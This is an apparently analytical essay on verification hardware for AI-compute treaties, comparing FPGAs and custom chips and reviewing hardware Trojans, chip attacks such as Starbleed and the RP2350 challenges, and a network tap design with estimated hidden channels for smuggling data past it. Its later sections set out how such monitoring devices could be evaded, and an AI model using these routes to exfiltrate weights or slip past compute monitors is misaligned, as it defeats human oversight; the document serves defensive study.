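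Mal-Sarkar and colleagues also think testing is less reliable than Trimberger suggests. A circuit that copies a secret key does not make the chip malfunction, so testing the security features may not reveal it. Running three copies of a function and comparing their outputs by vote takes a lot of space and power, and it fails if the Trojan alters the voting circuit's output. In their simulations, a version they developed used considerably less power for the same or better protection. Voting catches only wrong answers, so a Prover would still need to limit what the module can send out in case a Trojan leaks data while every copy answers correctly.

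Once a treaty named the chip to be used in a governance module, the factory would know its purpose, and later production runs could contain a Trojan made for it. The parties could avoid this by using chips that distributors already had in stock before anyone proposed the treaty. Part of the argument for the 6502 would then apply, since its designers could not have anticipated warhead inspections. An FPGA made before 2020 is older than the flexHEG papers and vastly faster than any chip from the 1970s. The vendor could still have built in a general-purpose back door, because the use of its chips in military and telecommunications equipment already made them worth attacking.

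Both sides can also buy the same chip model on the open market. Each could bring half the chips, and together they could mix them and randomly choose which to dissect and which to install. Neither would have to accept a delivery from the other, and an ordinary distributor would not know which chips were for the treaty. But both halves would come from the same vendor, so mixing them would not protect against a function built into every copy.

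### What a closed design conceals

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and his colleague Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, an FPGA that its maker marketed for military use. They said that anyone with the right key could disable or reprogram the chip, even if the user had locked it with their own key.

Microsemi, the American company that sold the chip, replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*, whose headline wrongly calls the company Chinese, Microsemi said that it had designed no feature to get around user security and that the internal test facility worked only if customers supplied their own passcode. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe)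 in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reproduces another part of the reply, in which Microsemi said that its highest security setting disabled passcode access. The researchers answered that the key was identical across four of the company's product families.

Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, reports that Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory's test interface. He also says that he and Woods never claimed that China had inserted it, which many headlines had suggested. He thinks only a new chip design could remove the problem.

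Inspecting the chip under a microscope would not have exposed the problem. The circuit was part of the company's own design, so the die would have matched the layout. Finding a test interface would not have been suspicious either, because manufacturers need them to find faulty chips, and harmless chips usually have one. To learn what the circuit could do, an inspector would have to understand the design itself, which FPGA vendors rarely publish. This secrecy also limits the benefit of publishing the configuration. If only the vendor knows what the bits mean, outsiders can read the hardware code but have to trust the vendor's software to translate it faithfully.

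An FPGA also contains more hardware for the same job. Kuon and Rose compared an Altera Stratix II FPGA with standard-cell ASICs, both on 90-nanometre processes, across a range of circuits. For designs that used only lookup tables and simple storage, the FPGA needed on average 35 times the area. It was three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much dynamic power (the power used to switch the circuits). For designs that also used the chip's fixed memory and multipliers, the FPGA needed 18 times the area. Kuon and Rose estimated that very heavy use of those blocks could bring the ratio below five.

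Hashing is mostly plain logic, so the higher figure, 35 times the area, is probably the relevant one. Imaging time grows in proportion to area, so for the hashing chip with 250 SHA-256 cores, the time per layer on the same process would rise from 42 minutes to about a day. That covers only the part of the FPGA that the design fills, because Kuon and Rose left out unused area. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hashing cores would fill 13 per cent of a modern FPGA. At that share, one microscope would need about eight days to image each layer of the whole chip. Ten layers would take 11 weeks, compared with seven hours for the custom chip.

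Designers can make the FPGA smaller and faster by choosing a newer process, but they then lose the advantages of large features. With an FPGA, the parties have to study the blank chip only once. When the rules change, they inspect a new file, while a custom chip would need a new design, a new production run and another round of dissections.

### Locking the configuration

Being able to change the file later allows updates, but it also allows tampering. Vendors encrypt the file, and many also include a check that rejects altered versions. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020), in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, broke this protection in FPGAs from Xilinx, one of the two largest makers. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) lists the affected parts as Virtex-6 chips and the Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex families of the 7-series. These made up a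 large share of the Xilinx FPGAs then in use. The flaw was in the hardware, so owners could remove it only by replacing the chips. Moradi considered it highly unlikely that the newest series had the same flaw.

If a governance module's configuration were already published, letting an outsider read the file would do no harm, as long as the file did not contain the module's private keys. But the researchers could also change the configuration, which is a serious problem because an attacker could load one that looked normal from outside and ignored the agreed rules.

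*Bitstream Breach* (Elinoff, 2020) reports that Xilinx said the only proven way to carry out the attack required close physical access, and that it advised customers to add tamper protection. The Bochum researchers thought a remote attack might eventually be possible. The need for physical access is reassuring for most customers, but a Prover has the module in its own building for years, so the security of the configuration would depend on the enclosure.

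The parties could instead make the file impossible to change. Some FPGAs can be configured only once. With ordinary FPGAs, the parties could put the file in a read-only memory chip inside the enclosure and open the enclosure together to replace it. Either method rules out remote updates. That would work for a licence checker, because its rule need not change when the treaty does. A flexHEG that has to recognise new training methods would need frequent updates, so the parties would have to rely on the update mechanism.

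The ordinary FPGA also has to load the right file at every start. Inspectors can hash the memory chip to learn which file it holds, but they have to trust the FPGA to load only that file. This is a good reason to study the loading circuit more closely than the rest of the chip. The circuit is small compared with the grid, it handles every configuration, and an attacker who controlled it could defeat both the published file and the random arrangements.

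### How far open tools have come

In a March talk at the European Space Agency, Milanović and Engelhardt (2025) said that usually only one set of tools exists for a given FPGA. They work for YosysHQ, which develops open-source alternatives. The company extended nextpnr, an open-source place-and-route program, to support the NG-Ultra, an FPGA that engineers could previously use only with the vendor's closed software.

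With a second set of tools, rival states could each compile the agreed hardware code with a different tool and check that the two configurations behave the same way. The configuration files would differ because the tools place the logic differently, so the states would have to compare the recovered logic or test results. ESA's *Developing an open-source tool for a European space-grade computer chip* describes this cross-checking as a main benefit for spacecraft designers, who mostly worry about accidental errors. Two tools that share code could share deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

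nextpnr supports a growing range of chips. In June 2024, its project page listed three families from Lattice, an American company, and one from Gowin, a Chinese company. By December 2025, it had added the NG-Ultra and the GateMate, a German FPGA, but support for Xilinx chips was still unfinished and outside the main release. A separate project, F4PGA's *FOSS Flows For FPGA*, covers the Xilinx 7-series, the generation whose protection the Bochum team broke.

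GateMate's software comes closest to what rival states would want. Its manufacturer's page, Cologne Chip's *Toolchain & Downloads*, offers a complete set of open-source tools for turning hardware code into a configuration file and loading that file onto the chip. Most open tools for other FPGAs began with volunteers reverse-engineering the file format. Cologne Chip supports the open tools for GateMate, so inspectors have less reason to fear that the format contains settings nobody has discovered.

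Open tools do not yet support the fastest FPGAs. Cankaya says commercial FPGAs costing a couple of thousand dollars can process more than 800 gigabits a second, twice his estimate of the user traffic of 100,000 GPUs. The NG-Ultra is ESA's example of the largest FPGA with open tools, and it has about as many lookup tables as the chip in the hashing estimate. But ESA's *An open source FPGA toolchain for a European space-grade FPGA* (2024) lists support for high-speed input and output as a possible future improvement. So the open tools could configure hashing cores on an NG-Ultra but not connect them to a fast link.

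None of these tools includes the drawings the factory used to make the chip. They show inspectors how to program the FPGA, but the chip could still contain an undocumented test interface like the one in the ProASIC3. Open designs exist for some security processors. Petrie and Aarne suggest one of them, OpenTitan, as a possible foundation for the guarantee processor. It is a published design for a chip that guards a computer's start-up. The parties could load such a design onto an FPGA, but that would not make the FPGA's own design any more open. If they manufactured it as a fixed chip instead, they could compare the silicon with a published layout, but they would have to dissect a new batch after each change.

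Cankaya mentions that some FPGAs with a specially protected supply chain are already used in air-defence communications, so a country can trust an FPGA enough for very serious uses. A rival would have little reason to share that trust, because the protection consists largely of control by the first country's suppliers.

### Four ways to build the module

An FPGA and a custom chip are the obvious candidates for handling fast traffic. For slower jobs, designers could also use a microcontroller, which combines a small processor, memory and other circuits on one cheap chip, or build the circuit from discrete parts with a few gates each.

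| | What inspectors must check | Speed | Changing the rules | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | The blank chip, the configuration file and the tools | Over 800 Gb/s in fast commercial parts | Load a new file | A hidden function in the vendor's design, or a swapped file |
| Custom chip on an older process | The hardware code, the layout and a sample of dies | About 400 Gb/s of hashing with 250 cores | Make and dissect new chips | A change that the microscope misses |
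| Off-the-shelf microcontroller | The whole commercial chip and its program | At most 128 Mb/s for an 8-bit chip at 16 MHz | Load a new program | Undocumented functions and weak protection of the program |
| Discrete logic parts | Every component and connection on the board | About 160 Mb/s for one hash core at 20 MHz | Rewire or replace the board | A substitute component with a hidden chip inside |

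The microcontroller figure assumes one byte per clock tick, which no real program would reach, but a microcontroller is still fast enough to check a licence. Security is its weaker point. Skorobogatov reports that most of the microcontrollers, smartcards, secure memories and FPGAs he tested over more than ten years were vulnerable to attack. His list of chips open to low-cost attacks includes the ATmega family, and a chip from that family ran the British-Norwegian information barrier. Another problem, shared with closed FPGAs, is that the buyer gets a complete commercial design with features the module does not need.

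Discrete parts avoid most of that, since an inspector can cut open a component with a handful of gates and understand all of it. But they quickly become impractical as the job grows. One SHA-256 core has to store 1,024 bits, which would take 128 eight-bit packages, not counting the circuits that do the mixing. At 20 MHz it would hash 160 megabits a second, so matching the 400-gigabit traffic would take 2,500 cores and 320,000 packages for storage alone. Discrete logic suits counters and timers, or a simple cut-off switch that a more complicated chip controls.

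For a licence checker, an FPGA with fully open tools currently looks like the best of the four. The design is small enough to audit completely, the traffic is slow, and the parties can start with existing chips. The case for an FPGA is much less clear for hashing at 400 gigabits a second. A custom chip on an older process would give inspectors a published layout and far less silicon to image, while an FPGA fast enough for the job would have a closed design and be made on a newer process. If the hashing rule never changes, the custom chip seems easier to trust, provided the parties have time to manufacture it.

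## Does a simple, published design help defenders or attackers more?

The licence checker and the hashing chip are small enough for two rival states to audit in full, and a full audit needs a published design. But the Prover gets the same drawings as everyone else and keeps the modules in its own building. A simple, published design makes mistakes and hidden functions easier to find, but it also makes an attack easier for anyone who gets through the enclosure. Whether it helps defenders or attackers more therefore depends on the type of attack.

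### Testing every case, or proving it

A licence checker compares an expiry date with its own clock. If both are 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and a tester trying a billion pairs a second would need 585 years. With 20-bit numbers there are 2^40 pairs, which take 18 minutes. A clock that counts in hours needs only 20 bits to run for 119 years, so a designer who accepts dates precise only to the hour can have every pair tested. But each extra bit doubles the testing time, and one SHA-256 core stores 1,024 bits, far too many for anyone to try every state.

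Formal verification instead covers every case with a proof. For example, a circuit can compare two numbers by starting at the highest bit and stopping at the first bit where they differ, because the number with the 1 there is larger. An engineer proves that this method works for one-bit numbers and that it still works when another bit is added, so it works for numbers of any length. A proof-checking program confirms each step of the proof.

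The best-known example of this in security software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware). Gerwin Klein and his colleagues proved in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools. Testing had already found 16 defects, and the proof work found another 144. Klein's team assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. For some processors, later work checked the compiled program against the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

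Proving the correctness of the 20-line update checker that Petrie and Aarne wrote as an example would take about a week at seL4's rate of effort per line. The hash function and signature checker that it calls would need their own proofs. Hardware makers use similar methods on small parts of large chips. For example, Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on some of the small control processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified.

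OpenTitan, the published security-chip design suggested as a foundation for the guarantee processor, has no proof of the whole chip. Its engineers use formal tools on selected blocks, such as the logic that routes interrupts and pins, and rely on simulation for most of the rest. A property proved for one block also depends on assumptions about neighbouring blocks. The random number generator draws on electrical noise, and no proof about logic gates can show that the noise is unpredictable.

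A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If engineers prove that the module accepts an update whenever enough parties have signed it, a back door that accepts one unsigned update would not contradict the proof. To rule that out, they have to prove that the module accepts an update *only* when enough parties have signed it, and prove something similar about everything else the module can output. Popryho and colleagues note that formal methods can expose a Trojan without a clean reference chip only when the specification captures all permitted behaviour, which is realistic for few kinds of design. A licence checker is one of the better candidates, because its single output either lets the AI chip run or stops it. A flexHEG with general-purpose software has far more behaviour to specify.

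### What happened when a chipmaker invited attacks

Publishing a design helps defenders only if capable people examine it. To encourage this, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered a prize for breaking the security of its RP2350, a microcontroller launched in August 2024 that sells for about a dollar and includes secure boot and circuits for detecting voltage glitches. The company has published the chip's boot code but not its layout. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a one-month, $10,000 prize for the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, where it stores keys. The company wanted to find weaknesses before customers built the chip into secure products.

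Nobody won by the deadline, so the company extended it to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries and paid each the full $20,000. The security firm Hextree, which the company had hired to examine the chip, found a fifth attack. Some of the attackers disturbed the chip with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser so that it skipped a check or misread its settings. Another security firm, IOActive, read the memory itself with an ion beam, though only as combined values of neighbouring bits. In their joint paper, *Security through Transparency*, the attackers (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) stress that the attacks worked despite the chip's dedicated countermeasures.

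Two of the flaws affect how much a review can find. The first came from an extra defence against power faults. The chip read a known value next to each security setting, and an attacker could make it use the known value as the setting. The second was in boot code that the company had partly hardened against faults. The compiler happened to arrange the instructions so that skipping either of two led to a dangerous start-up mode, and someone reading only the source code would not have seen that arrangement.

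About a year after the launch, the company released a corrected revision called A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers changed some of the wiring layers, which also hold the boot code, without changing the transistors. The revision fixed the weaknesses behind four of the five attacks, but not the ion-beam readout, because that weakness is in the memory cells. By then the company had sold more than half a million boards carrying the RP2350. It had no workaround for two of the flaws, so owners of the first version could fix those only by replacing the chip.

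A second Raspberry Pi challenge offered $20,000 for extracting a key from the company's hardened version of the AES cipher by measuring the chip's power use. The code shuffles the order of operations and splits each sensitive value into several random pieces. For example, a secret bit *s* might become three bits whose exclusive-or is *s*, any two of which look random. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, nobody had won after almost six months, so the company turned off the shuffling and later set the deadline at 31 October 2026. One reader commented that the bounty was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

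In November 2026, Tattikota and Immler reported in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* that they had extracted the key. They worked outside the contest and argue for independent assessments because researchers can find the terms of bounty programmes unacceptable. At least one attack has also succeeded against the corrected A4 revision. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes a laser attack on a single A4 chip, using a set-up costing about $250,000.

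The RP2350 is a cheap commercial part, and a dedicated governance module should resist attacks better. But the second prize went unclaimed for more than a year, which reflected who had tried to break the cipher code, though it looked like evidence that the code was secure. To test a governance module, rival states would need several teams with enough money, at least one of them answering to each side, and no contract that lets the module's maker delay the results.

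### What an attacker gains

An older process gives an attacker bigger targets. Infrared light passes through silicon, and ordinary lenses focus it to a spot about one micrometre across, with an area of roughly 0.8 square micrometres. On the imaging estimates, a gate covers 3.2 square micrometres at 90 nanometres and 0.31 at 28, so the spot fits inside one gate on the older chip but covers two or three on the newer one. An attacker can therefore more easily disturb a single gate on the older chip without upsetting its neighbours, although larger transistors take more energy to disturb. Wider wires are also easier to target with a needle or an ion beam, and a chip with fewer wiring layers has less metal in the way.

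A separate module also has exposed connections. Petrie and Aarne note that signals that never leave the AI chip are much harder for an attacker to modify, and that a module added afterwards may be easier to disconnect. So the features that make a module easy to audit and to fit to any AI chip also make it easier for an attacker to reach. They suggest placing the guarantee processor close to fragile parts, such as tamper sensors, so that an attacker cutting towards it would break one of them.

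Publishing the hashing chip's layout saves an attacker the work of reverse engineering it, but that work would probably take a state only weeks. One microscope could image the whole chip in a few hours. Secrecy offers more protection to a chip with billions of transistors, but a rival would refuse to accept a chip that complex without seeing its design.

Leaving out countermeasures makes a module easier to audit, because there is less hardware to inspect, but also easier to attack. Splitting every secret value into three pieces, for example, needs three times the storage, plus extra circuits to compute on the pieces. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. Using three processors would allow a two-thirds vote but triple the amount of silicon to inspect. They add that one compromised processor might then be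 able to sabotage the AI chip's work.

The best option is to give the hardware a job that doesn't require keeping a secret. A licence checker holds no private key, so measuring its power use reveals no secret. It still needs protection against faults that make it skip the check, but this can be simple, for example repeating the check several times and stopping the chip if the answers differ. A module that signs its own reports or encrypts traffic holds private keys, so it needs protection against both power measurement and faults.

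Simplicity also encourages the parties to use identical modules, so that each side inspects a single design. An attacker who finds a flaw in one module can then use the same method on all of them. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty and assigns thousands of experts to find such a flaw. If the flaw is in fixed logic, the state that benefits from it has no reason to let anyone replace the hardware.

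### Can the defences stay secret?

Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how the most secure commercial devices resist tampering. In April 2025 they counted four products at the highest level of FIPS 140, the American standard for rating cryptographic devices, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. They attribute the lack of information to the common practice of security by obscurity in hardware, a field they describe as "more offense-dominant than cryptographic security". Nobody had publicly broken the four devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

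The secrecy of commercial tamper-resistant designs is a serious objection to an open module, because the companies that sell them would have a commercial reason to publish if openness made them stronger. But their customers generally trust the manufacturer and want to keep thieves out. In a treaty, the Prover is the likely attacker and also has to inspect the device before letting it near its data centre. The Prover has to examine every defence because any of them could hide a listening device, and after that the defence is no longer secret from the Prover. Rivals therefore cannot get much use from secrecy, even if it works well for banks.

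A published design can still rely on a secret that differs in each unit. Cryptographers design ciphers so that everything except the key can be public, and a physically unclonable function applies the same principle to hardware. The device derives a key from small random differences left by manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne suggest basing one on the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Both states could know exactly how the mesh works, but drilling through it would change those properties and destroy the key. However, deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and a skilled attacker might read the key from the chip's circuits while the device is using it.

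Publication also gets riskier over time. Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, told a reader that the best policy may change as the number of devices with critical flaws in the field grows. Publishing a flaw before installation requires a redesign, but publishing one afterwards may give the Prover a working attack on thousands of modules. The parties could reasonably publish everything before manufacture and agree on a private channel for flaws found later. But that channel would have to reach both governments at once, so the Prover's government would still learn of the flaws.

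### An illustrative model

A small calculation shows how the two effects compare. The numbers are invented, and only the relationships between them matter. Suppose a design contains *N* flaws. Reviewers find and remove each one with probability *d*, and an attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability *a*. A given flaw then leads to a break with probability *a*(1 − *d*). If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one break is

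1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*

A complex design has many flaws, and reviewers miss more of them, but each is also harder for an attacker to find. Reviewers cannot remove some physical weaknesses, such as memory cells that an ion beam can read, so *d* is zero for these.

| | Flaws (*N*) | Review removes (*d*) | Attacker finds (*a*) | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic flaws, complex design | 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 40 per cent |
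| Logic flaws, simple design | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 per cent |
| Physical weaknesses, complex design | 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 18 per cent |
| Physical weaknesses, simple design | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 67 per cent |

The simple design is a quarter as likely as the complex one to be broken through a logic flaw, but nearly four times as likely to be broken through a physical one. An attacker who can try both breaks the complex design 51 per cent of the time and the simple one 70 per cent. On these numbers, the simple design is the worse choice unless something else keeps the attacker away from the chip.

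The result is sensitive to two inputs. For logic flaws, the simple design remains safer as long as reviewers remove more than about 52 per cent of its flaws, well below the 90 per cent in the table. For physical weaknesses, the two designs are equally safe if an enclosure protects only the simple chip and cuts the attacker's chance of success from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent for each weakness. A small module may be easier to enclose, but Petrie and Aarne want the casing to surround the AI chip as well, which would benefit both designs.

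The RP2350 suggests that setting *d* to zero is too pessimistic for some physical attacks. Its maker fixed four of the five weaknesses that attackers reported, because those four were errors in code or logic that a physical disturbance exposed. If review removed 80 per cent of the simple design's physical weaknesses, the chance of breaking that design would fall from 67 to 18 per cent, level with the chance for the complex design. Assuming 80 per cent is generous, because the maker could fix only the weaknesses that someone had found, and researchers later broke the fixed revision.

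Real flaws are not independent either. One mistaken assumption can produce several, and a saboteur will put a flaw where reviewers are least likely to look. The model also gives only the chance that somebody breaks the design, not how many modules the attacker could then defeat.

### Five kinds of attack

Simplicity helps defenders most against a hidden back door. A small chip has few places to hide an unexplained circuit, and inspectors can compare the silicon with the published layout. Publishing the layout gives a saboteur at the factory no new information, because the factory already has it. Inspectors could still miss changes that a microscope doesn't reveal and weaknesses planted in parts that are hard to describe mathematically. Even if the chip passes every check, the casing around it could contain a weakness.

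Defenders also have the advantage on **design errors**, provided that paid experts review the design before manufacture. A licence checker is small enough for engineers to prove its logic correct, test the short comparisons completely and have hostile teams examine the rest. This advantage shrinks quickly with each new function. An encryption module or a general-purpose guarantee processor needs much more code, and a serious error found after installation could affect every unit.

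**Physical probing and fault injection** favour the attacker once the enclosure fails, especially if the chip is made on an older process. The cost of equipment will not deter a state. Suppose an attacker needs one day per module with a $250,000 set-up like the one used on the A4 revision. One set-up would take 27 years to get through 10,000 modules. A hundred set-ups would finish in 100 days and cost $25 million, compared with $300 million for the 10,000 AI chips behind those modules at $30,000 each. The one-day figure is a guess, and opening an enclosure without leaving traces could take far longer. Defenders therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and seals, because an attacker would find it hard to handle 10,000 modules without leaving evidence. These measures do not help against an attacker who needs to open only one module to steal a model.

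Simplicity does little to prevent key theft or counterfeiting. Anyone can manufacture a copy of a published module, with the rules removed, that looks and behaves like the original. The private key distinguishes the real one. A licence checker without a key cannot prove over a network that it is genuine, so inspectors must identify it by its seals and physical markings. For modules with keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching the production line publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders can check whether the lists agree. A counterfeit would then need a stolen key to pass as genuine.

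A simple change to the way a chip stores keys can make them harder to read. IOActive's ion-beam method could reveal only whether at least one of two neighbouring cells held a 1. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each secret bit as either 0,1 or 1,0. Both pairs give the same result under that method, so an attacker can't distinguish them, but the secret takes up twice the memory. Raspberry Pi also recommends deriving the secret by hashing a larger block of such data, in case someone finds a way to read the cells separately. These measures don't protect the keys that authorise updates or licences, which are kept in government offices. A thief who stole enough of those keys could control every module without physical access to any of them.

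**Routing work around the module** is the attack that simplicity does least to prevent. Even a small, flawless module on the network card cannot report a computation that never sends data through the card. Petrie and Aarne also list secret bridge devices that combine supposedly separate clusters, and workloads disguised to look compliant. They compare these with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped to make cars pass official tests. That fraud would have worked even if the test equipment had been perfect.

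Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate job for the Verifier, which has to account for the use of known data centres and also look for hidden ones, including large collections of chips scattered across many sites. Besides the devices, they would use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods do not share the module's flaws, so a single bad circuit would not defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues also expect that verification based on chips and attached devices can be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. A simple module can leave fewer ways to defeat the device, but the Verifier has to find hidden computers by other means.

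### What AI changes

Engineers now use language models at most stages of checking a hardware design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that list what a chip must protect, suggest threats, write tests and draft properties for a formal tool to prove. Some propose repairs, and one set of prompted models outperformed earlier automatic repair methods on a group of security bugs. The models still make things up and have trouble with large designs, so Hasan and colleagues insist on checking the models' output by simulation and formal proof.

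Hasan and colleagues also tried an automated workflow on the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator, an AI chip design that Nvidia has published. The workflow found that the block that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the chip never checks whether the sender has permission. It then wrote a test bench and sent 31 requests, of which 30 reached the internal units and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products based on the design are vulnerable, because another part of a finished chip might filter the requests first.

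A skilled reviewer would probably have found this too, since the block's code keeps its "ready" signal permanently on and the request format has no field for permissions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of automated review's speed than of its depth. It is still useful for a governance module, because a design that fits in one block is about the size such a workflow can handle.

Language models may help more with formal proofs. They make mistakes, but a proof-checking program rejects any step that does not follow, so neither state has to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even know which country built it. If models could write most of a proof like seL4's, they would save much of the 11 person-years that proof took. People would still have to agree on the specification, and a model that drafts one could leave the same gap as a careless engineer. Each state could have its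 own models look for behaviour that the other's specification omits.

Attackers can use the same tools on the same published files. Machine learning also speeds up reverse engineering, so keeping a design secret protects it less. A saboteur could privately run a Trojan detector, such as the one by Popryho and colleagues, and keep adjusting a Trojan until its gates ranked low for suspicion. Probing and fault attacks depend more on equipment and access to the chip, so AI probably helps less with those, although it could help attackers find the right place and moment faster.

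When the tools improve matters more than who has the better ones. Before manufacture, defenders can correct whatever flaws the tools find. After that, the logic is fixed, and each improvement in the tools helps only the attacker. In the illustrative model, doubling the attacker's chance of finding each leftover logic flaw raises the chance of a break from 40 to 64 per cent for the complex design and from 10 to 18 per cent for the simple one. If better tools also halved the share of flaws that reviewers missed, the two changes would cancel out exactly. The parties should therefore repeat the review with the newest tools just before manufacture, and again before they install the chips, when rejecting a batch is still cheaper than recalling it from the other side's data centres.

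## Can the module be built without any chip that both sides trust?

The inspections and reviews described so far are all meant to get two rival states to trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks this is the wrong goal, because it requires proving that nothing is hidden in a chip, and an attacker needs only one hiding place that the inspectors did not think of. He proposes that each state trust only its own chips. The two sides' chips would connect through parts simple enough for both to inspect, and each side would get a copy of everything the other's chips send.

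Under this arrangement, a hidden circuit can exist without doing harm. If the Verifier's chip contains a circuit for stealing model weights, the Prover can detect stolen data without opening the chip, by comparing the chip's entire output with what it calculates that output should be.

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applies the idea to a whole data centre. It treats every processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made and assembled it domestically. It recommends that researchers give very low priority to building general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals both trust.

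### Why a piece of glass is easier to inspect

An optical splitter copies the signal in a fibre without processing it. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Another kind guides the light through channels in a small glass chip. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, and network equipment already uses isolators to protect lasers from reflections.

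A processor's output can depend on anything it has received before, which is why a hidden trigger can stay inactive through years of testing. An optical splitter has no memory or logic, so its output depends only on the light entering it at that moment. The inspector only has to confirm that the part is glass and that nobody has hidden electronics in its housing. Splitters need no power, so a battery or an extra wire would be a clear sign of tampering. Cankaya suggests making these parts quick to swap, so that either side can pull one out without warning and send it to a laboratory.

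Splitters divide the light, so each receiver gets a weaker signal, and it is still unclear how well they work on the fastest links inside a data centre. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying this. An observer's receiver may also miss a message that the sender has hidden in the light's polarisation or in a second wavelength. The design therefore needs devices that receive the signal and resend it with a new laser.

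### The Secure Gateway Device, step by step

The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose, called the Secure Gateway Device, is built around these optical parts. It sits where the data centre connects to the outside world, just after the equipment that removes internet encryption. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover keeps the keys so that auditors can decrypt the records later. An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

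1. **Shared random numbers.** Before the packet arrives, the Prover's device and the Verifier's device each choose a list of random numbers and exchange hashes of the lists. They then reveal the lists and combine them.
2. **Rewriting.** A device called an active warden overwrites every field in the packet's header that the sender could have chosen freely. It fills padding with zeros and takes numbers from the shared list for fields that have to be unpredictable.
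3. **Re-timing.** The warden holds packets for a short time, for example 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. **Hashing.** The Verifier's processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size.
5. **Checking the hashes.** A splitter gives the Prover a copy of every hash on its way to the Verifier. The Prover calculates the same hashes and compares them.
6. **Re-timing the hashes.** The Prover's own device receives the hashes and sends them on, which removes any signal hidden in their timing or light. Another splitter lets the Verifier's processor confirm that the Prover's device did not alter them.

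Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them, so the devices combine a number from each side. If the Prover's number is 1011 and the Verifier's is 0110, the devices write 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly, and neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the hash. A side could still refuse to reveal a list it disliked, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a fault. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in order, and both sides check through splitters that the warden took the right one.

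A customer can hide data in packet header fields. For example, the computer that opens an internet connection can choose the connection's port number, so a customer can send one secret bit by picking port 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The warden substitutes a random port and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection and, for some protocols, logic to renumber every packet.

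The warden is therefore complex, and two states would have trouble auditing it together. They don't have to, because each can compare the warden's inputs with its outputs. But each state needs a checking device that it trusts and that can keep up with the link.

Hashing needs much less logic. Cankaya wants the taps to use fixed circuits that read only a packet's outer structure and never interpret its contents. Here a small trusted computing base protects each state's device from attack by the other, and neither state has to convince its rival that its own device is clean.

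In his overview, the taps also sign their hashes. The Prover can recalculate a hash but not a signature, because the private key is inside the Verifier's tap. Many signature methods use a random number that the signer picks, and a malicious tap could hide stolen data in it. The parties could prevent this by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature per message.

### What can still get out

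Cankaya and colleagues tested the design only as a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 10,000 times slower than the 400 gigabits a second they estimate for a large data centre. The simulation supports the logic of the protocol, but it can't show whether the optical parts work or whether the device would survive an attack. Cankaya and colleagues say the design still needs empirical validation and testing by hostile experts.

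Similar components run at high speed elsewhere. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden on a programmable network switch, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading traffic. Each of these systems has a single owner who trusts the equipment. Cankaya writes that nobody has built an active warden in FPGA logic, which he considers a better fit for a treaty than a programmable switch.

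The team also estimated how much a Prover could smuggle out past the device:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits a second | A fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of the packets | Potentially very high | A fixed order of connections |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Looking for suspicious failure rates, or adding fake failures at random |
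| Choice of words in model outputs | About 40 megabits a second | Exactly repeatable computation |

Packet order can carry information to anyone watching the cable. If 1,000 connections share a 100-gigabit link equally, the choice of which connection sends next can encode about 10 bits per packet. At 200 bytes per packet, the link carries 62.5 million packets a second, so the order could carry roughly 600 megabits a second. In Cankaya's earlier description of the device, the warden released packets in their original order, which would have left this channel open.

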